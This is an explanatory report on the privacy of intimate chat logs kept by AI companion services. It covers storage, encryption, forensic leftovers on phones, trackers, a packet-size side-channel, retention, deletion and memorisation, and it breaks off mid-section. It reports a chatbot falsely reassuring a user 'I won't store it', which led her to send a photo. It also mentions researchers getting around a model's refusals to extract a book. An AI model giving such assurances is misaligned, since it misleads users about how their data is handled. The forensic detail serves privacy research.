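# Protecting intimate conversation logs held by AI companion services

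## What a companion chat log contains and who holds copies

An AI companion service is an app or website that offers an AI character as a friend, partner, lover or confidant. The user types or speaks, and a language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) writes the character's replies. The conversation can go on for years. Replika, launched in 2017, is the best-known early example. On Character.AI, users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Nomi.ai lets one person have several long-term partners at once.

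A chat log is the stored text, voice, images and prompts of a user's conversations, along with the data attached to them. Attached data that is not content, such as the time, device, payments and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), is called metadata. The operator is the company that runs the companion service and decides what to store. The model provider is the company whose language model writes the replies, though some operators use their own model.

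The best recent usage figures are for Character.AI, because its bankruptcy forced it to disclose them in court. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, swore in October 2026 that it has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). In a January lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) had put the monthly figure at over 20 million. The company was closing open-ended chat to under-18s around then, which may explain part of the gap, or the two may have counted differently. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total number of current and past users at about 163 million. For privacy, that total matters at least as much as the monthly figure, because a log can remain after a person stops using the service.

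Wider surveys don't separate companion services from general chatbots. Gallup found that 33% of more than 16,000 young people had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*), but people can use ChatGPT that way too.

### What people tell a companion

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America about their romances with AI characters. Some used companion services and others used general chatbots. All 17 described sharing more as they grew attached. Thirteen had disclosed personal details, including sexual experiences, photos, traumatic memories, medical conditions, finances and gossip about other people.

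Users disclosed information partly because they felt invited to reciprocate when the character shared something about itself. One man, who used both Character.AI and ChatGPT, began with his first name, age and country, and later found it hard to think of anything he would hold back. Reassurance from the character also encouraged disclosure. A woman using ChatGPT hesitated to send a photo of herself, but sent it after the reply included the words "I won't store it". A language model has no control over what the company running it stores, so it could not guarantee this. By contrast, a Character.AI user stopped sending photos of his real face after the character told him not to.

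Seventeen volunteers are too few to estimate a rate, and the people most ashamed of these relationships probably didn't take part. The volunteers were also relying on memory. Still, the trend was the same in every interview, and it means that users tend to share their most sensitive material long after they have clicked through the privacy policy.

The best source of figures mostly concerns general chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a poll of 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. Of all respondents, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 73% called themselves open and honest with it. Only 31% had strong trust that the conversations were private, which suggests that many people confide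 in AI without being sure the chat is private. Rates of disclosure on companion services may well be higher, because the poll included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement and just 9% reported romantic chat.

Three invented messages stand in for this material from here on, and the later sections on law test each statute against them:

- Message A, a sexual fantasy: "Last night I imagined you tying my hands and telling me what to do. I've never told anyone I want that."
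- Message B, a health disclosure: "I haven't got out of bed since Thursday. It's the depression again, and since the HIV result in March I can't face anyone."
- Message C, an affair: "I've been sleeping with Daniel Moreau from accounts since spring. His wife has no idea."

### The path of one message

Suppose a user sends message B. Companion services publish little about their systems, so the table shows the usual path through a chat app on rented servers. A particular service may skip or add stops.

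| Stop | What is there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | The typed text, often with a local copy of the chat | Anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Operator's server | The message, plus the context that the software adds | Engineers with access to live systems; in principle, the cloud company that owns the machine |
| Model provider | The message and its context | The provider's systems, and any staff who review requests |
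| Reply | New text, often restating the disclosure | Everyone above, on the way back |
| Database | Both texts, with an account number and a time | Operator staff with access; anyone who steals their credentials |
| Memory summary | A few extracted facts | The same staff; the user, if the app displays it |
| Moderation queue | Flagged messages and the lines around them | Reviewers, who may work for a contractor |
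| Analytics | Session times, clicks, purchases | Product and marketing staff; outside analytics and advertising firms |
| Backup | A copy of the database | Staff who hold the backup keys |
| Training set | Selected chats | Engineers and data labellers; now and then, users of the trained model, if it reproduces a passage |

The model provider's row covers more than the newest message because a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. To make the character seem to remember, the operator's software sends the character's description, the memory summary, the recent conversation and the new message with every request. The model provider therefore receives message B when the user sends it and again with each later message, until newer text pushes it out of the request.

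Of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues examined, Kajiwoto and Rubii let users choose among a range of language models and versions. If different companies own those models, switching models can change which company receives the chat text.

Cloud companies and other contractors also hold copies. Character.AI keeps every exchange on cloud firms' servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In its bankruptcy, the company asked the court to let it pay up to $2.5 million in old bills from key suppliers, including those cloud firms, Rijo reports. It told the court that it could not replace these suppliers.

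The memory summary is the copy that users think about least. Software might extract "HIV positive, diagnosed in March; recurrent depression" from message B and store it separately from the message. That line would be more useful to a thief or blackmailer than a month of conversation. Six of the 14 platforms let users edit what the character remembers.

Moderation filters look for sexual content and signs of self-harm, so human reviewers are much more likely to see messages containing either than small talk. The filter's result can also become part of the record. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it flagged, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's notice that 42 attorneys general are contesting the sale of those chats.

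Analytics systems normally carry metadata, not the text of chats, but they send the metadata to more companies. Rijo reports that Character.AI began showing advertisements through several advertising networks in mid-2025. An ad request normally carries the phone's IP address and often a device identifier. One of the interviewees suspected that shopping recommendations echoed her chats with an AI partner, but nobody tested this.

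### Encryption in transit and at rest

A Nomi.ai user told Ma and colleagues that he trusted the company partly because its people "insisted that it's encrypted". The messages may well be encrypted, but that doesn't establish who can read them.

Encryption in transit protects a message while it moves. The phone and the operator's server agree on a temporary key, which the phone uses to scramble the text and the server uses to unscramble it. Someone watching a café's Wi-Fi or the mobile network can see which service the phone contacted, when, and roughly how much data passed, but not the words. The protection ends at the server. The operator's software then sends the text over a second encrypted connection to the model provider, which also unscrambles it.

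Encryption at rest scrambles stored data, with the key held in a separate system, so someone who steals a disk or copies a backup file without its key can't read the logs. But the companion service has to show users their old messages and feed them to the model, so its software constantly uses the key to decrypt them. Employees with database access can therefore read the logs, as can an intruder who has stolen one of their passwords. The operator can also read them whenever it wants to or has to.

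Messaging apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, in which only the endpoints hold the keys. In a companion chat, one endpoint is a language model on a company's computer, and the model needs readable text to write an answer.

### What a log holds besides text

Of the 14 platforms, 12 supported audio, 10 voice calls and 9 images. A voice recording can identify a user even if their account name is false. Character descriptions can also be revealing, because users who write them often describe what they want in a lover and sometimes base the character on a real person. One service, Virtual Lover, matches users to characters through a questionnaire about their preferences.

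Character.AI also links each chat to metadata, including the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data, according to the Illinois Attorney General. A subscription paid by card can connect a pseudonym to a legal name. Some services require a selfie or an identity document to check the user's age, sometimes through an outside vendor.

Metadata can do harm even if the conversations stay private. One in seven US adults aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships chats with an AI romantic companion, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, which covers a Wheatley Institute survey of 2,431 people. The institute's own *Secret Soulmates* notes that many of these users hide at least some of this activity from their partners. A card statement or a list of login times can reveal it.

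Search histories are sensitive too, and a search account can tie them to a person just as firmly, but a search proves less about that person than a chat message does. A nurse, a student or a worried friend might search for "HIV symptoms", while message B shows who is ill and since when. Chat logs are also long. At Character.AI's average of 120 minutes a day, a user spends about 60 hours a month in conversation, and the log reads as a continuous story that includes the user's motives and feelings.

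The log also describes people other than the user. Daniel Moreau, in message C, never opened an account or accepted any terms, and he has no way of knowing that the record exists, so he can't ask about it. Some users try to protect such people. One interviewee covered the faces in photos, and another used pseudonyms. But a pseudonym does little to protect someone like Moreau when the log also gives his department and the user's employer.

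### What users fear

Users have been working out these risks on the discussion site Reddit. In *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) studied how they do this. They found 79 subreddits (topic forums) devoted to 21 companion apps and searched them for terms such as "privacy policy", "logs" and "delete account", which produced 2,909 posts from November 2024 to November 2025. ChatGPT helped to sort the posts by type of concern, and a researcher checked which ones were relevant. The researchers then grouped the concerns by the stage of the relationship at which they mattered most.

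At sign-up, people objected mainly to requests for identity documents and face scans, which seemed out of proportion to a chat with a fictional character. One user balked at linking a personal email account. The paper's term for this pattern is "disproportionate entry requirements."

Their next pattern is intensified sensitivity in intimate use. Once the chats had come to feel like a diary, people worried about staff access, breaches and the use of their conversations for training. One user deleted an account after finding that the companion had saved notes about social anxiety and a traumatic experience.

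Conflicting privacy signals can lead to what is called "interpretive uncertainty and perceived surveillance". One user could not tell whether a privacy shield icon on the screen matched the written policy on outside models. Others took a correct guess about their country as proof of tracking. Users seldom distinguished between training, moderation and profiling, and generally felt watched.

The last pattern is irreversibility, persistence and user burden when people try to leave. One person cleared a chat, switched off the character's messages and archived the conversation, but still got notifications from it most days.

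Azam and colleagues present this as evidence of how users understand the services, not as an audit of any operator. They found the posts by searching for privacy terms, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the worries are among users in general. A few of the fears may be mistaken. People in the interviews also described trouble leaving. A Nomi.ai user said that the only real way to erase a chat history was to delete the character, and a woman who had deleted her account on another companion app kept receiving its promotional texts.

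## What stays on the phone and what leaves it

Some AI companion apps keep the whole conversation in readable text on the phone, even after the user has deleted it, so someone can sometimes read it without breaking into the operator's servers. Many also send details of the user's habits to advertising companies.

In *Ex Machina* (2026), digital forensics researchers Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues looked for both problems in six Android apps: Replika, Kindroid, Character.AI, Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI. The six have more than 25 million downloads between them, nearly all from Replika, Linky.AI and Character.AI. But Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, counted 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores, so the results are weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller ones.

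### Six apps on a test phone

The Louisiana team ran a virtual Google Pixel 8 on a computer and rooted it. Rooting removes the barrier that keeps each app's files private, so they could read everything on the phone. They opened an account on each app and chatted with the characters, using an interception program to read the traffic between the app and its servers, which encryption would normally hide. Then they copied the phone's app data and searched it for messages, login details and trackers (code that reports a user's behaviour to another company). They then deleted messages and accounts and searched again.

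| App | Where the chats were | Encryption on the phone | Data going to outside companies | What remained after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | On the phone, readable | None | Usage data, to Facebook, AppsFlyer, Adjust and Amplitude | Full history in crash logs, even after account deletion |
| Kindroid | On a server, within reach of a login token on the phone | Character details and memory only, with a weak password | Web tracking data, to TikTok, Facebook and others | No chats within reach after account deletion |
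| Character.AI | On a server, within reach of a login token on the phone | None, but no chats on the phone | Least tracking of the six | Deleted messages gone from the server's replies; backups unknown |
| Linky.AI | On the phone, readable | None | Behavioural profile and location, to Google AdMob and other advertising firms | "Cleared" chats still complete |
| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | On the phone, readable | None | Up to 41 measures of behaviour, to AppLovin; tracking data to ThinkingData and Unity China | Deleted chats in a side file of the database |

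Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI share a row because they are practically the same product. They offered identical characters and had the same database layout, voice service ID and advertising key.

### Reading chats from the phone

Besides the messages, Replika's database held some of the character's "internal thoughts" and a table of facts about the user. To find out what facts the app recorded, the researchers had another AI model chat with Replika while playing users with different Myers-Briggs personality types. The app recorded interests and personality traits. In effect, the table was a memory summary stored in readable text on the phone.

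Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI also let users message each other. The researchers recovered those messages too, so one person's phone can expose what other people wrote.

Character.AI and Kindroid kept their chats on servers, but anyone who could copy a working login token from the phone could still download them. A token is a string of characters that proves to the server who the user is. Apps usually store one after a login so that the user doesn't have to type a password each time. The researchers copied the tokens from the phone and used them to download the full chat histories.

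Kindroid was the only one of the six apps that encrypted any of its files on the phone. The encrypted files held the character's backstory, its memory of the user and instructions about how to talk to them. Kindroid used a strong cipher, AES-256, but the password was the user's account ID, which the app also stored on the phone. Anyone able to copy the encrypted files could therefore copy the password as well. The researchers wrote a short program that decrypted the files.

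The team then staged a mock criminal case by telling characters in all six apps that the user was short of money and thinking of robbing a convenience store. Every character advised against it. When told that the robbery had succeeded, some expressed relief that the user was safe and others supported the crime. The team's extraction tool recovered message histories from all six apps.

These results apply to rooted phones, which very few people have. A partner who knows the passcode can read current chats without root access by opening the app. Hidden copies of deleted chats are much harder for a partner to reach, because the usual way of rooting a phone wipes it first. Other apps on an unrooted phone can't normally open these files either.

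Police with a seized phone are better placed, because forensic companies sell tools that exploit software flaws to copy a phone's files without wiping it. With a warrant, police can look for the same files the researchers found. On a recent iPhone, the most thorough option is to copy the full file system, which works only while the phone is switched on. Arnoux's *SQLite Secrets* advises examiners to make that copy as soon as possible after a seizure, because data disappears with time. Arnoux works for MSAB, which makes such tools.

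### What deletion left behind

All four apps that stored chats on the phone failed to remove them properly. When the researchers deleted a Replika account, the app emptied its main database, but the complete conversations remained in its crash logs. Apps often send these logs to developers automatically to help them find out why an app failed, so chat text could also have left the phone this way, though the study covers only the copies on the device.

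Linky.AI's button for clearing a conversation started a new one under a new number and left the old one in the app's files. Users also could not delete their accounts from inside the app.

Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI removed deleted chats from the main database, but the messages remained in a side file. SQLite, the database software both apps use, can write changes to such a file before merging them into the main database. Comeaux and colleagues report that the messages survived even after "clearing all app data". This is odd, because Android's own command for clearing an app's storage normally removes such files. The researchers may have meant clearing everything from within the app.

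Kindroid and Character.AI handled deletion better. After the researchers deleted their Kindroid account, the login token remained on the phone but no longer gave access to any chats. Character.AI, the only one of the six that let users delete single messages, no longer returned those messages when the researchers requested the chat history from its server. Neither test could show whether the operator still had copies in its backups.

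The Louisiana study did not cover iPhones, but Hargreaves and Drury examined Replika on iOS in *Forensic Analysis of AI Applications* (2025). According to Comeaux and colleagues, the paper found that most processing happened on remote servers, but that identifiers and fragments of conversations were still accessible on the device. That is less than the Android team recovered from Replika. The app may store data differently on the two systems, or it may have changed between the tests.

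Replika's iPhone app uses Realm, a database program that can leave old data in its file. Realm writes each new version of the data to a free part of the file and keeps the previous version in case the phone crashes. Scraps of still older versions remain until the program reuses the space. *The Realm Files* (2025), a post on the examiner's blog Digital4n6 with Damien, describes 84 blocks of data that were in the previous version but no longer in the current one. A leftover scrap contained 18 strings that looked like ID numbers. None of the examples was a readable message, but a deleted message could survive in the same way.

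iPhone apps also keep temporary copies of what they load, called caches, outside their databases. Deleting a chat doesn't clear these caches, according to *How to recover deleted data from your iPhone* (2026) by Elcomsoft, which makes forensic software. Elcomsoft notes that an examiner can reach them only with a full copy of the file system. They are therefore mostly a concern for people whose phones the police might seize.

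### What the trackers receive

An advertising company doesn't need access to the phone, because the app sends it data. Comeaux and colleagues found detailed tracking in every app they tested except Character.AI. Character.AI now carries ads, so a new test might find more tracking there.

Replika stored usage statistics and an advertising ID, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. It sent data to Facebook; to AppsFlyer and Adjust, which measure how well ads work; and to Amplitude, which analyses how people use apps. Kindroid had no trackers on the phone but sent data through web-based trackers.

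Linky.AI's tracking was much more detailed. The app logged which characters users talked to, how often and at what times of day, and scored their engagement. It shared GPS location with AdMob, Google's advertising service for apps. It also auctioned advertising space to companies bidding to show an ad to a particular user. Some of these companies received signals from the app continuously, and others only while bidding. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI operated similarly and also sent tracking data to Chinese analytics services. Their bidding systems worked out the user's region from the IP address and passed it to advertisers.

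The researchers don't report any chat text going to trackers, but they could not always tell what the signals contained. Even without chat text, behavioural data can be revealing, because many characters on these apps are built around a particular fantasy. A list of someone's favourites, with the hours they spend on each, could disclose much the same thing as message A.

Character.AI sent the app the user's city, postal code, time zone and coordinates. This data went to the user's own phone, not to an advertiser, but someone with a copied login token could learn roughly where the user was as well as what they wrote.

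Encryption in transit does not protect data sent to a tracker, because the tracker is one of the endpoints. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025), which studied health apps rather than companion apps, found that the apps encrypted their traffic but also connected to many outside trackers, most of which profiled users for advertising.

### Flaws in the app's own code

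Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reports a scan of independent AI companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. The company sells automated security testing for apps, so it benefits when developers worry about security. It also withheld the apps' names because the developers had not yet fixed the flaws, which makes its claims hard for outsiders to check.

The worst leak of cloud keys was in a productivity chatbot, not a companion app. Its code contained an access token for OpenAI's models and a private key for the developer's Google Cloud account. Anyone could have copied both by downloading the Android app and unpacking its code. The Google key gave access to a project for invoices and billing, so it would have exposed conversations only if the developer kept them in the same project. Oversecured says developers often do this, but did not show that this one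 had. A companion app with a metaverse theme also had login tokens written into its code.

The second serious flaw was in a companion app that offers several voices. Android normally keeps apps out of each other's data, but this app displayed its chats in a built-in web browser window that ran code from any other app on the phone. If the user had installed a malicious app, it could have read the conversation, added fake messages or shown a false login screen.

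All the flaws were in the app developers' own code. Many companion apps are "wrappers" around another company's model, which leaves the developer responsible for logins, storage and security on the phone. The model provider's security doesn't protect these parts, even if a user chose the app because it runs on a well-known company's model.

### Guessing the topic of an encrypted reply

An internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi may be able to guess the topic of a reply from just the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

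Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token (a word or piece of a word) as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length, since the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. A packet carrying only the word "depression" is seven bytes longer than one carrying only "the". Over a whole reply, an observer on the network collects a long series of packet sizes and the pauses between them.

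McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested how much such a series reveals in *Whisper Leak*. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 general-purpose models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained software to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and timing alone. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the software had to recognise the topic in wording it had not been trained on.

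Each attack's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the software flags. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Scores against Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at a time, were 82% to 84%.

A sensitive topic would be much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those models, half.

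These projections are less reliable than the scores. Even if the software raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000. At that rate, an observer watching 10,000 conversations for one real target would get two or three false alarms and would catch the target only one time in five. In its blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft accepts that the amount of test data limits the estimates but still considers the attack a practical threat.

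There are also reasons to expect a real attacker to do better. The attack on GPT-4o kept improving as the researchers collected more recordings, up to about 121,000. They tested only single questions, and a long conversation would give an observer more data. Companion users talk for hours, but their chats also wander between topics, which might make any one topic harder to identify. McDonald and Bar Or did not test a companion service.

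They began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random filler to each piece of a reply to disguise the piece's length. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also fixed its service. All four had acted by October, but some other providers declined to make changes and some never answered.

On GPT-4o mini, filler lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft says the remaining risk is no longer practical. The projections partly support this. In an earlier test without filler, the attack had scored 93.4% on the Microsoft-hosted version of the same model. The projections for that score suggest that about 98% of flags would be false if an observer tried to catch 10% of the rare conversations, but that an observer who settled for 5% could still avoid false alarms.

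Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models but helped little with GPT-4o mini. Adding fake packets also lowered the scores but doubled or tripled the traffic.

These fixes may not protect the connection between a companion user's phone and the operator's server. When an operator uses OpenAI's models, OpenAI's filler protects the reply only as far as that server. Unless the operator passes the filler along or adds its own, someone on the user's Wi-Fi can still measure the packets. Microsoft advises users to avoid sensitive topics on networks they don't trust and to use a VPN, a service that routes traffic through its own servers. A VPN would also stop the café's network from seeing that the phone had contacted a companion service, although the VPN company could see it.

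## How long chat logs are kept and what deletion removes

Users can't see how long an operator's server keeps their messages. Usually the only evidence is the privacy policy, which the operator writes and can change. Replika keeps text chats for two years, while Character.AI sets no fixed limit. Deleting a chat or an account removes some copies quickly and others after weeks or months, and a few may never be removed.

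### What the operators promise

In *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), Zhan, Xu and colleagues analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six services: Replika, Nomi, Ani (a character in xAI's chatbot Grok) and the Chinese apps Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye. Two researchers sorted the contents by theme, such as retention, AI training and sharing, using categories that drew on European, Californian and Chinese privacy law. The team discussed doubtful passages but did not measure how often the two researchers agreed.

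Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) covered five apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*: Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship with a customisable character. They mainly studied design, using each app on a test phone and recording features that manipulate users. They also read the apps' policies for context, but describe them much more briefly.

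The table combines their findings with Replika's current *Privacy Policy* and a summary of Character.AI's policy from the legal website terms.law (2026). Software produced that summary, so it is weaker evidence than the policy itself. Linky's entries on deletion and advertising come from the phone tests by Comeaux and colleagues.

| Service and date of policy | Retention and deletion | Training on chats | Who may receive user data | Left unsaid |
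|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, current | Text for 24 months; photos, video and voice for 12; profile and memories gone within 60 days of account deletion | Small anonymised portions, for Replika's own systems | Model providers, hosting firms, authorities, a buyer; advertisers get no chat content | Backups; a deadline for erasing chats after account deletion |
| Character.AI, 1 July 2026 | As long as necessary; popular public characters can outlive the account | Yes, with no general opt-out | Contractors, advertising firms, authorities, a buyer | Any fixed period; which users' chats go into which training |
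| Nomi, 14 April 2023, with undated terms | "Immediately deleted and cannot be recovered" | Yes, with no opt-out | Whoever the "core functionality" requires | The names or types of recipients |
| Linky, as read in December 2025 | Clearing a chat left it on the phone; no account deletion inside the app | An "any purpose" clause would allow it | Advertising firms, for behavioural data | Users' rights under European law |
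| Grok's Ani, 10 July 2025, with terms of 4 November 2025 | Deletion requests join a queue | Yes, with an opt-out in the settings | Contractors, affiliates, authorities | When outsiders get access |
| Maoxiang, 2 December 2025 | Logs kept for as long as Chinese law requires | Yes, with an opt-out in the settings or on request | Affiliates, contractors, regulators, outside content reviewers | Technical limits on what the reviewers can do |

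Replika gives the most precise periods, but its 60-day promise covers the profile, memories, diary and preferences, not the conversations. Replika does promise permanent removal of chat history and photos on its help page *How do I delete my account*, so the omission may be careless drafting. Still, the policy sets no deadline for deleting the chats.

Deleting a single conversation is harder than deleting an account. According to Mozilla's February 2024 review, *Replika*, users could not delete messages without deleting the whole account. Replika now lets users ask it to remove sensitive information they have shared, but its policy describes self-service deletion only for accounts.

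Some records are kept after an account is deleted. Replika keeps payment records, along with the email address and plan, for ten years from the end of the year of purchase. The record of a subscription bought in March 2026 would stay on file until the end of 2036, showing that the person had paid for an AI companion even after their chats were gone.

Character.AI has an unusual exception to deletion for characters that users have published. It can keep a popular one active after its creator deletes the account, so a character modelled on a former partner could go on talking to strangers. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company also argues its policy lets it pass user data to a buyer.

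### Broad permissions

Grok's terms include a licence to share what users write for "any purpose", which Zhan and colleagues found to be in direct conflict with Grok's own privacy policy. Rauh and colleagues found the same phrase applied to the use of data in Linky's and Nomi's documents, and they consider it a breach of the European rule that a company must stick to the purposes it has stated. Such wording would cover training, advertising and sale. That doesn't prove that any of the three companies has done these things, but users would find little in the documents to help them challenge a company that did.

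Other clauses are nearly as broad. Replika's terms of 7 February 2023 require a perpetual and irrevocable licence. Nomi's terms permit the use of user content in a financing or sale of the service. Zhan and colleagues argue that such licences defeat the purpose of any opt-out from training. This argument is overstated for European users, because a copyright licence doesn't cancel a legal right to erasure. It is stronger where users have no such right.

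All six services in the study reserved the right to use chats to train or improve their systems. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao let users refuse, and Zhumengdao required them to write to the company to do so. None of the six explained what triggers sharing with outsiders, or how often it happens.

Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky can change their terms immediately and without notice, according to Rauh and colleagues. Of the six services in the other study, only Grok published earlier versions of its terms, so most users can't look up what they agreed to. Stable terms would not fix what Zhan and colleagues see as a basic flaw in asking for consent at sign-up. Users agree before they form the attachment that led Ma and colleagues' interviewees to share more.

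Neither study shows that companion services are worse than other AI products. Zhan and colleagues did not compare them and acknowledge that similar licences appear elsewhere. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six US developers of general chatbots all trained on users' chats by default and that some appeared to keep them indefinitely. Companion services differ from general chatbots mostly in what people write to them.

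Replika deals with that problem by telling users in its policy not to share data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, and it forbids sharing other people's personal data. All three invented messages would break these rules. The user who sent message C would also be responsible for making sure that Daniel Moreau received notice of Replika's privacy policy. However, Rauh and colleagues found that the character's "diary" in the app seemed to encourage more personal disclosure. Replika's App Store listing describes conversations as "private and not shared with any third parties", but its policy names outside model providers among the recipients.

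### What remains after a deletion

Suppose the user who sent message B deletes the conversation the next day. Companion operators publish little about what happens after a deletion, so most of the steps here are based on common engineering practice.

A deleted message can disappear from the screen before the service erases it, because many databases only mark a deleted record as hidden until a separate job removes it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, the company erases deleted chats with ChatGPT, a general chatbot, from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already stripped them of identifying details.

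A message deleted from the live database can remain in backups for weeks or months. Operators copy their databases regularly so that they can recover from a failure or an attack. Removing one message from a finished backup would mean unpacking, editing and rebuilding the file, so operators normally wait for the whole backup to expire. If an operator restores the database from that backup in the meantime, the deleted message comes back unless the software has kept a list of deletions and applies them again.

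Copies held by suppliers are outside the operator's direct control. The model provider may have received message B dozens of times. Replika removes some identifying details from conversation data before sending it to suppliers and requires them to delete it promptly, but lets them keep it longer for "service integrity, security, or legal compliance". It also promises to pass users' deletion requests on to its suppliers, but users can't check whether the suppliers act on them.

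Message B mentions depression and days in bed, so a self-harm filter might well flag it. The copy in the moderation queue, the risk score and any reviewer's notes can then be kept on different schedules from the chat log. Replika uses automated systems, and people where necessary, to find messages that suggest a crisis. It also keeps some data after an account is closed if there is a dispute, or a risk that one "might arise". An operator could apply that exception to almost any distressing conversation, the kind users are most likely to want deleted.

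Deleting a chat may not delete the memory summary made from it. Replika keeps memories for as long as the account exists and text messages for 24 months. A line such as "HIV positive, diagnosed in March" could therefore remain for years after the message it came from is gone, even if the user never deletes anything. On services that let users edit the character's memory, the user has to find and remove that line separately.

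Deletion on the server also does nothing about leftovers on the phone, such as the full conversations in Replika's crash logs.

### Chats inside a trained model

An operator can't delete a chat from a model trained on it the way it deletes a row from a database. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. No single parameter holds the chat. Erasing its influence completely would mean retraining the model without it, which costs far too much to do for one request. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but these usually only approximate full removal.

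A model mostly learns general patterns, such as how people write about depression, but sometimes it also memorises a passage, meaning it can reproduce the text word for word. Researchers test for this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the real text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the original. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

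Commercial models can memorise almost an entire book. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the book almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after the researchers got around its refusals, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%.

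A model is much less likely to memorise a private chat than Harry Potter, because copies and quotations of the novel are all over the internet, while message B probably occurs once. The risk goes up if a user tells the same story every night, or if an operator fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) by running through a small set of chats many times. Even then, an attacker would need to guess how the passage begins. Any model would complete "I've been sleeping with" with a plausible name, and the attacker would have no easy way to tell whether that name was memorised or invented.

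Operators reduce the risk by removing personal details before training. Replika says it takes small portions of messages and immediately anonymises them to train its safety systems and improve the chatbot. But free text is hard to anonymise. Even without an account number, message C still contains Daniel Moreau's name and where he works in the company. Anonymising also makes later deletion harder, because the operator can no longer tell which user a snippet came from.

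Character.AI trains on some user data after removing personal information, and users in the European Economic Area and the UK can opt out, according to Martisiute's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026), a post for DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services. The policy allows broader use, and terms.law lists chats, voice recordings and device identifiers among the data the company may use for training.

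The Kentucky Attorney General accuses Character AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. If that is true, people wrote some of those chats before they could have known about this use. An opt-out would help them little, because opt-outs normally apply only to future training.

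### When a court forbids deletion

A court can also order a company to stop deleting chat logs. The clearest example involves ChatGPT rather than a companion service. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work, and they complained that OpenAI was still deleting them.

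On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most business customers that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, and so were business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

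OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. A user who deleted a chat on 20 May would normally have expected OpenAI to erase it by 19 June, but under the order OpenAI moved it to a separate store.

The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The two sides had agreed to this, and Wang approved it on 9 October. OpenAI went back to its 30-day rule, but it did not have to erase the logs it had already set aside, which remained available for the case. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

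The same could happen to a companion service, even if its operator isn't a party to the lawsuit. If the operator bought its replies from OpenAI on standard terms in the summer of 2025, the order would have covered OpenAI's copies of the chats, whatever the operator had promised its users. A privacy policy can't rule this out, and most include an exception for legal duties. But a company can only preserve what it still has, so the order didn't cover chats that OpenAI had fully erased before 13 May.

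### What a 30-day limit would change

Operators have reasons to keep logs. Replika says in its policy that it uses conversations to let the character learn about the user and to keep the history the same across the user's devices. It also cites safety, investigating misuse, and defending against legal claims.

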